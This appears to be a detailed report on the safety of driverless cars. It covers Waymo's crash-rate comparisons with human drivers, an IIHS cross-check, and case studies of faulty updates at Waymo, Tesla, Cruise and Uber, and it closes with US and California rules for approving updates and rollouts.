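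Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company's crash rate resembles the second figure, so comparing it with the first would make the robotaxis look about twice as bad as they are.

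The researchers then raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally that people don't report to the police. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Finally, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

The newest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, also matches the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data and applied the result to 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., when they are two to six times the average. Waymo (2026) says the share of driving its cars do overnight is four times the average human driver's.

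Against this benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77–88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80–93%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78–100%). Drivers in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the local average, depending on the outcome. The reduction in injury crashes would therefore be between 69% and 75% against the unadjusted average. The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage considerably, but it remains large with each of these choices.

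### An independent check

Scanlon and colleagues' study comes from Waymo's own research programme, so IIHS's separate analysis is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021–2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars.

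Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty range for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure matters because a robotaxi that brakes abruptly could cause other drivers to hit it from behind.

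Teoh and colleagues compared all Waymo crashes that should have been reported with only those human drivers' crashes that actually were reported. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported. If exactly half of the human drivers' crashes were missing from the count, Waymo's crash rate would be 84% lower than theirs.

The two sets of results differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different periods and measure different outcomes, and Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as police-reportable may explain IIHS's smaller reduction. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. Neither city's figure deserves as much weight as the total.

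Jang's analysis avoids the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. In 2021–2024, the share of crashes that involved a turn across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the ratio was 1. These results are consistent with a fleet that rarely starts a crash, but they can't show how often it crashes.

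The IIHS study covers driving only through the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven more than 80% of its driverless miles since then. An independent check that takes 18 months to appear mostly covers software that is no longer in use. Teoh and colleagues say that reading crash descriptions by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

### Objections to the comparison

Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 28% caused an injury overall, but 44% did when a passenger was on board. If the same ratio applied to the crashes on Waymo's page, and every car had carried a passenger, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 72%.

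Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not a passenger is present. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, so empty cars can explain only part of the difference.

Streetsblog NYC objects that the human driver is a "way too low" bar. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo says the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads. It also says that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The time-of-day adjustment strengthens Streetsblog's objection, because it gives more weight to the hours when impaired driving is most common. A sober driver would also have avoided some of the night-time crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Of the 359 injury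 crashes it says it avoided in the study, 189 would have occurred between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*.

A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, made a somewhat stricter comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, which was 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than for people driving recent car models. Its advantage over drivers in general was only slightly larger. The comparison with recent models accounts for newer cars but not for drunk driving among the human drivers.

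Speed also affects the comparison, because slower crashes injure fewer people. 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IIHS study, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results therefore don't apply to unmapped or rural roads. Waymo's page also leaves out freeways, because the company has driven few miles on them so far.

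### Tesla, Cruise and fleets in China

Other companies have too little data for a similar judgement. The same Chinese report, citing the news site Electrek, puts Tesla's driverless total at 380,000 miles in late July 2026. At the human rate in the IIHS study, average drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance and a 21% chance of having none. Even a crash-free record would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's system drives better than the average person.

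Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because it lacked comparable mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used San Francisco mileage from filings with California regulators and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. That comparison covered only about one million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles. Waymo's record therefore can't be generalized to all driverless cars.

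The US order doesn't cover driving in China. To judge an operator such as Baidu's Apollo Go in the same way, researchers would need its driverless mileage, a complete list of its crashes and police data from the Chinese cities where it operates. The US figures can't replace these data because streets, traffic and reporting habits differ.

### Safety drivers and takeover counts

Before driverless service began, the only road data on automated cars came from cars with a safety driver. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one crash per 42,017 miles in these test cars between 2014 and 2017, compared with one per 500,000 miles in conventional cars. Much of this twelvefold gap could come from differences in reporting, because California required test companies to report damage of any amount, while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported.

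In 2020, Waymo published a fuller record, covering 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles driven with no one at the wheel up to September 2020. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* counts 47 contacts with other road users, some of which happened only in Waymo's simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company said that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions but not in severe ones, and that the driverless miles were far too few for a comparison.

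Safety drivers prevent some crashes, so a supervised fleet's crash rate reflects both the car and the driver. Companies also keep safety drivers for harder conditions, such as a new city. A lower crash rate after a company removes its safety drivers may therefore come from easier conditions as well as better software.

Takeovers, also called disengagements, are much more common than crashes, but using them to compare safety requires knowing how many would have ended in a crash. Suppose one company has a takeover every 1,000 miles, and 1 in 1,000 would have led to a crash. Another has a takeover every 10,000 miles, and 1 in 100 would have led to a crash. Without their safety drivers, both would crash once per million miles, although the first company's takeover rate is ten times as high.

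Takeover counts are especially unreliable for judging updates. A release that brakes more smoothly may make safety drivers less nervous, so they take over less often even if the car handles emergencies no better. A company can also lower its count by choosing easier routes or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Engineers can still learn from takeovers by replaying each one, as the bus developers did, but the number per mile is a poor measure of safety.

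### Looking for the effect of a release

Waymo's published totals cover all its driverless miles since the service began. The company says splitting the totals by software release would leave too few crashes per release to draw firm conclusions. It also points out that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling releases is reasonable for judging whether driverless cars have reduced crashes so far, but not for judging the latest release.

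Successive totals give some idea of the trend. The table shows the reductions that Waymo reported at four dates, compared with human drivers.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | | | 80% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

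The reduction in injury crashes barely changed while the mileage grew almost fortyfold. The reduction in airbag crashes also barely changed, though over a shorter period. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024, against an expected 78, a reduction of 83%.

Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 95% in six months, but this is weak evidence of improvement because both percentages correspond to about three crashes. Waymo drove another 100 million miles without adding one to the count, which had a 17% chance of happening at its earlier crash rate. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, so recent months may be incomplete.

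Waymo's raw rate of injury crashes went up. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, and the page now gives 0.67. The early figure is based on about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.23.

Cumulative totals change slowly, so it makes more sense to look at the newest miles separately. If the human benchmark for each city has stayed the same, Waymo's 82% reduction at the end of 2025 implies about 112 injury crashes up to then, which leaves about 71 for the first half of 2026. The rate would have risen from 0.66 to 0.71 per million miles, with a 95% interval for the change from a 20% fall to a 45% rise. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives a rise of about a third, with an interval from a 15% fall to a doubling. Neither result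 is clear evidence of a change, but half a year of driving by the whole fleet, presumably with several software releases, was too little to rule out a substantial increase.

The mix of cities where the fleet drove also changed. Phoenix accounted for 40% of Waymo's miles in its first four cities up to the end of 2025, but only about 26% of the miles added there in the next six months. The share in Los Angeles rose from 22% to 32%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates that Waymo reported 2.9 crashes of any severity per million miles in Phoenix and 7.2 in Los Angeles. At the paper's rates for the four cities, the shift in mileage would raise the fleet's overall crash rate by about 14% even if the software stayed the same.

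More freeway driving will have the opposite effect. Awan reports that across 50 urban areas, human drivers' fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. As Waymo drives more on freeways, an overall crash rate that included those miles would fall even if the software stayed the same. Waymo's percentages account for differences between districts, and the company plans to report freeways separately, but anyone who uses raw crash rates has to correct for both district and road type.

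Jang's insurance study is a rare attempt to separate software versions, and it treats each release as a new risk. Its 648 Waymo crashes, from June 2025 to April 2026, have only three version labels among them. Either Waymo issued just three versions in those eleven months or a label covers many releases. Earlier records can be even vaguer. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) shows an April 2024 Waymo crash whose version entry is only "5th Gen", the name of a whole generation of the system.

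The insurance model's estimates imply that the most common software version is about 14 times as likely to crash as the older one, which is not believable. Waymo publishes its miles by city but not by version, and the study describes dividing them only by city, so a version may have more crashes because more cars were using it.

Better labels alone would not reveal most new faults. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month, which at its usual rate means 11 or 12 injury crashes. Suppose a release introduces a fault that causes one extra injury crash every 5 million miles, and every car uses that release for a month. The fault would cause three or four more injury crashes, raising the monthly rate by 30%. An analyst checking for unusually bad months, with a 5% limit on false alarms, would have only about a 23% chance of noticing. The injury crash rate for the month would still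 be 77% below that of human drivers, and the cumulative reduction would fall only from 82.1% to 81.8%.

Waymo could better compare old and new releases during a gradual rollout, when cars with each release drive in the same cities on the same days. This would remove the effects of season and location, though there would still be few crashes to compare. If Waymo published the miles driven with each release in each city, outsiders could make the same comparison and combine the results over many rollouts.

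Some faults would not appear in a crash analysis. According to a repost of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), robotaxis blocking junctions or delaying ambulances rarely show up in the federal reports, because the order covers collisions. An update could make such obstructions more common without changing the injury rate.

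## Cases in which an update or a staged expansion failed

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses more often after a software release in August 2025. Every affected car had a fix by mid-November, but a year later US regulators were still asking whether it had worked. Driving past a stopped school bus seldom leads to a collision, so this fault may not show up in crash totals either.

### Waymo and the school buses

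Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus is showing its red lights and stop arm. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed correctly but then drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the regulator of a defect.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had not caused this behaviour before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

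This regression would have been hard to find by testing the new predictions alone, because they might have matched recorded traffic better than the old ones did. Engineers would have had to run the whole system beside a stopped bus for as long as children take to board. Waymo also presumably prepared the release over the summer, when few school buses run, so its latest driving logs would have contained few examples. The recall report doesn't list the tests the release passed, though Waymo's rules require a readiness decision for every version.

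Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on with the stop arm still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case, and knew of 12 citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

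Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. When the company filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, all of them already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions.

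School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin school district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November about five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. The district demanded that Waymo, in the meantime, stop operating for just over eight hours a day, around the start and end of school. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined.

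Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix because the rollout only began on 5 November, and some cars did not get the new software until 12 days later. A case from the following January is more informative.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a five-lane street in Austin. Its software sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives this account in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

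The car had behaved correctly until the remote agent answered, so this was a different fault from the one in the recall, and the November software could have been working as Waymo intended. Remote assistance, which is meant to be a safeguard, made the car less safe than if it had simply waited for the stop arms to fold.

The incidents continued into spring. The NTSB added one from 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according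 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

A majority after the fix doesn't show that the fix made no difference, because the period after it was much longer. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, or roughly seven a month. If the fix cut that to two a month, the next seven months of school would bring 14 more, so most of the citations would come after the fix even though the rate had fallen by about 70%. The fleet was also growing and the district was watching more closely for violations, both of which could raise the count. The causes of the later incidents, which NHTSA also asked about, will therefore be more informative than the count. If many involved remote agents, the software fix may have worked even though children were still in danger.

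Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that no incident had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers set a low standard, and five of them passed the same bus on 12 January. But Waymo's replies don't include the number of stopped buses its cars meet, so outsiders can't calculate how often the cars fail or compare them with human drivers.

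### Tesla's beta 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a faulty release of its Full Self-Driving beta within about a day. The software steered and braked on city streets while selected owners supervised. On 23 October, chief executive Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that internal testers had found a regression in version 10.3 that affected some left turns at traffic lights, and that a fix was in progress. Tesla released 10.3 that weekend. Within hours, owners reported false collision warnings and sudden braking with nothing in the way.

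In its recall filing (NHTSA campaign 21V-846), Tesla traced the problem to two processors in the car's computer that could lose contact with each other after the car woke from a low-power mode. The networks that process video then ran irregularly and could miscalculate a nearby vehicle's speed, making a collision seem imminent. This was a fault in the computer's operation rather than forgetting in a retrained network, but it had the same effect, because braking that had worked in the previous version no longer did.

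Tesla stopped further installations, returned cars to version 10.2 and sent out a corrected version on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and more than 99.8% of them had the correction by 29 October. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and the remedy appears to have worked for this fault.

Musk responded to complaints by saying that internal testers could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions, "hence public beta". He was partly right. If the fault appears on one trip in 500, internal testers who make 200 trips have a 67% chance of missing it, while 11,704 owners who each make one trip should experience it about 23 times. But a smaller group would also have found it quickly. If Tesla had first sent the release to 2,000 cars, about four owners would have experienced the fault on their first trip, and far fewer people would have been driving behind a car that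 might brake for no reason.

The Tesla fault was discovered much faster than Waymo's because it was common and there was always a driver in the car to notice it, whereas an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to report that it passed a school bus. Tesla could also restore the old version immediately. Restoring the pre-August software might have stopped Waymo's cars from leaving school buses too early, but it would also have brought back any faults that the August release had fixed. Waymo didn't state in its recall report whether it had considered doing this.

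### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway driving to the public in three areas in November 2025 as part of a staged rollout, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026). The first known problem occurred five months later.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did this on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

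In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed the May cases on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so Waymo did not attribute the fault to a recent update. The weakness had probably been present throughout the staged introduction, including more than a year of rides by employees.

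Twelve of the 13 events occurred on two days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the number of different closures they have handled matters more than the number of cars or miles. Suppose the software misreads one closure layout in 50. A test fleet that meets 30 different closures has a 55% chance of missing the problem, however many miles it drives between them. A larger fleet can then send several cars into the same closure before anyone intervenes.

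Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and let remote staff help more when a car entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every vehicle had the update by 29 June.

The return came nine days after the first installation. Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 different closures without wrongly entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. This estimate uses the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths. The cars could hardly have met that many closures on real roads in nine days, especially with freeway driving restricted, so Waymo must have based its decision to return largely on simulation, closed-course tests and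 judgement.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closure on US 101 in California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

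Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, although California's order applied only in that state. By then, it was offering freeway rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The wider halt made sense because the cars share software, so a fault in it would probably affect cars in other states too.

Waymo then issued two more recalls, which Sinkewicz (2026) reported on 21 November in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

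The new freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The June recall had already listed 13, so at least some of the 11 presumably happened after the June remedy. That remedy may have made such entries rarer, but it didn't make the cars reliable enough to keep driving on freeways. At the end of November, Waymo had no final fix and its cars were still off freeways.

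Waymo dealt with another road hazard by restricting where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo changed its weather rules and maps the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Such a restriction takes effect quickly and can't make a driving model forget anything, but it protects the cars only where Waymo predicts flooding.

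In all three of these Waymo faults, a car could detect the hazard and still do the wrong thing. It could stop for a school bus and then prioritise getting out of the way, or detect water and just slow down. Testing only whether a model recognises buses, cones or water would therefore miss part of the problem. Engineers also need to test scenes in which two reasonable aims conflict, such as a blocked lane on one side and a closed lane on the other, and to decide beforehand which aim should take priority.

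### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

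That November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and described the software fault in its filing. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, and after some side collisions it was designed to move the car out of traffic. This is a reasonable response to a scraped door, since a stopped car can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. Engineers from Exponent, a consulting firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software had not kept track of her.

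Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. At those rates, a fleet had only a 5% to 39% chance of even one such collision over that distance, so earlier stages of road testing could easily have missed this kind of collision.

A written test could have covered the danger even if no one had foreseen the whole chain of events. Engineers could require the car to stay still after any collision with a person until someone confirms that it is safe to move. They could then test this rule with a dummy beside, in front of and under the car. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, so the company would also need a way to get staff or emergency services to it quickly.

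Cruise at first continued its driverless service. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. Cruise replied that it had played the full video at a meeting the day after the crash.

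The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024. It found that employees had tried to play officials the full video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they hadn't told the officials about the dragging. Although the firm was working for Cruise, it blamed the company's poor leadership and adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not conclude that the employees had set out to deceive officials.

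Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension and changed the software to keep the car still after such a collision. It resumed supervised driving in 2024, but General Motors ended its robotaxi funding that December, before Cruise had returned to driverless service. As a result, nobody knows how well the software change would have worked in the conditions that led to the injury.

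### The death of a pedestrian during Uber's tests

Test vehicles can kill people before a service has any passengers. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

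| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before acting |
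| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The developers also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

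Uber had added the one-second pause because the software often detected emergencies that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. Automatic braking was limited to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needed about 28 m to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. When the pause began, the car was already slightly too close to stop in time. Immediate braking at the limit would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, if the brakes had responded without delay.

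Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator as the main safeguard, but she was watching a phone, and the NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down at it. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked recordings to see whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture, along with Arizona's limited oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs.

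Uber's earlier test record gave little warning that an operator might not be watching for a pedestrian. Its cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, which suggested that other drivers were the main concern.

Improving the software can make a test that relies on a human operator more dangerous. Operators stay alert when they have to correct the car every few minutes, but they start to trust it after seeing it drive well for weeks. If a new release halves the number of situations that need a takeover but triples the share that operators miss, unhandled failures rise by 50%. Operators' attention therefore needs checking after each update, as well as the software.

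Uber stopped its road tests after the crash. It returned to public roads in December 2018 with two operators in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and the one-second pause removed. It also ran the revised software on data from the crash and told the NTSB that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This shows that the engineers had corrected the known case. But the software, like Gong and colleagues' planner, was tested on a scene its developers already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

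### How the cases differ

The companies reacted at very different speeds, and a quick reaction did not guarantee a lasting fix.

| Case | First known event | First withdrawal or limit on driving | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the recall report | More violations, at least one with a different cause |
| Tesla 10.3 | 23–24 October 2021 | Within about a day | No known return of this fault |
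| Freeway closures | 11 April 2026 | April 2026, then again on 19 May | More entries, and a second recall |
| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | No return to driverless service |
| Uber | 18 March 2018 | Straight after the crash | Revised software braked in a replay of the crash |

Tesla's fault was the easiest to repair because engineers could identify the broken connection between two processors and check that it no longer failed. Encounters with school buses and road closures vary much more. After the Phoenix incidents, for example, Waymo worked on planned closures, and a month later its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. For such faults, a company needs test cases that differ from the ones its engineers used to write the fix.

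The cases also call for different checks before a release. Comparing the new version with the deployed one, scene by scene, could have exposed the school-bus and Tesla faults, provided the tests included a loading bus and a car that had just left low-power mode. It would not have exposed the freeway fault if both versions had it. Cruise needed to test what the car does after a collision, which most driving scenes don't include. Better software tests would have helped Uber too, but its test programme also depended on someone watching the road, which Uber had done too little to ensure.

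Nobody can calculate from these cases how often updates fail, because updates that work produce no recall and companies don't publish how many they release. For example, the recall reports link one of Waymo's faults, the one involving school buses, to a particular release. The failure rate would be one in ten if Waymo issued ten releases in the year around it, but one in 50 if it issued 50. The cases also leave out updates that prevented crashes, because prevented crashes aren't reported.

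The list of known failures is also incomplete. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and the district complained publicly. The same fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer in a city without such cameras. Companies also differ in how readily they issue a recall. Waymo issued one after a single empty car drove into floodwater. A company that waited for more incidents would have fewer recalls, even though its fleet would be more dangerous.

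## What regulators require before an update or a wider rollout

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after an August 2025 update that no US regulator had to approve. In China, a carmaker would have had to file such an update with a ministry before releasing it. In Europe, a carmaker would have had to determine whether the update affected anything an authority had approved.

### US federal law

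In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA doesn't check this before the sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets how well an automated system must drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. This requirement suits a measurement like braking distance much better than a judgement about safe driving. A company can replace the driving software in all its cars overnight without asking NHTSA, as long as the cars still meet the standards.

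Federal regulators act after a release, through recalls. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must also notify owners and fix the defect free of charge, which it can do with an over-the-air update. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall but may have to prove its case in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. For a software fault, that evidence builds up only as cars fail on the road.

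A regression is a defect in this legal sense only if it adds unreasonable risk, so an update that makes a car slightly worse at merging may break no federal rule.

NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the planned chapters include safety cases and monitoring after deployment, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and is intended to replace the current state-by-state rules.

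### California's permits

California is the main exception to the rule that manufacturers need no approval beforehand. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

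Each permit adds requirements to the one before it. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must first test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, which must cover AI safety, and list the software version in each test vehicle. It can't charge passengers in either test phase.

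California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires applicants for deployment to submit a year of crash reports, hard-braking events and, for driverless cars, cases where a car got stuck in a traffic lane. The department can ask outside experts to review the safety case. It approves the application if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

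The mileage minimum is too low to show much about safety. At Kalra and Paddock's rate for reported crashes, human drivers would average about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of driving that far without a crash. The rule also doesn't require all the miles to come from the same software version. The minimum ensures that a company has some experience on the roads it wants to use, but the evidence about serious crashes has to come from the safety case.

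After deployment, a manufacturer needs fresh approval to

- change the level of automation,
- drive on a new type of road,
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph,
- enter a new area,
- remove a restriction, such as one on weather,
- add a vehicle make or model, or
- change the days or hours of operation.

For cars, a change on the list requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The list mainly covers where and when a car drives, rather than how it drives. It does not include new software releases, even if engineers have retrained the whole driving model.

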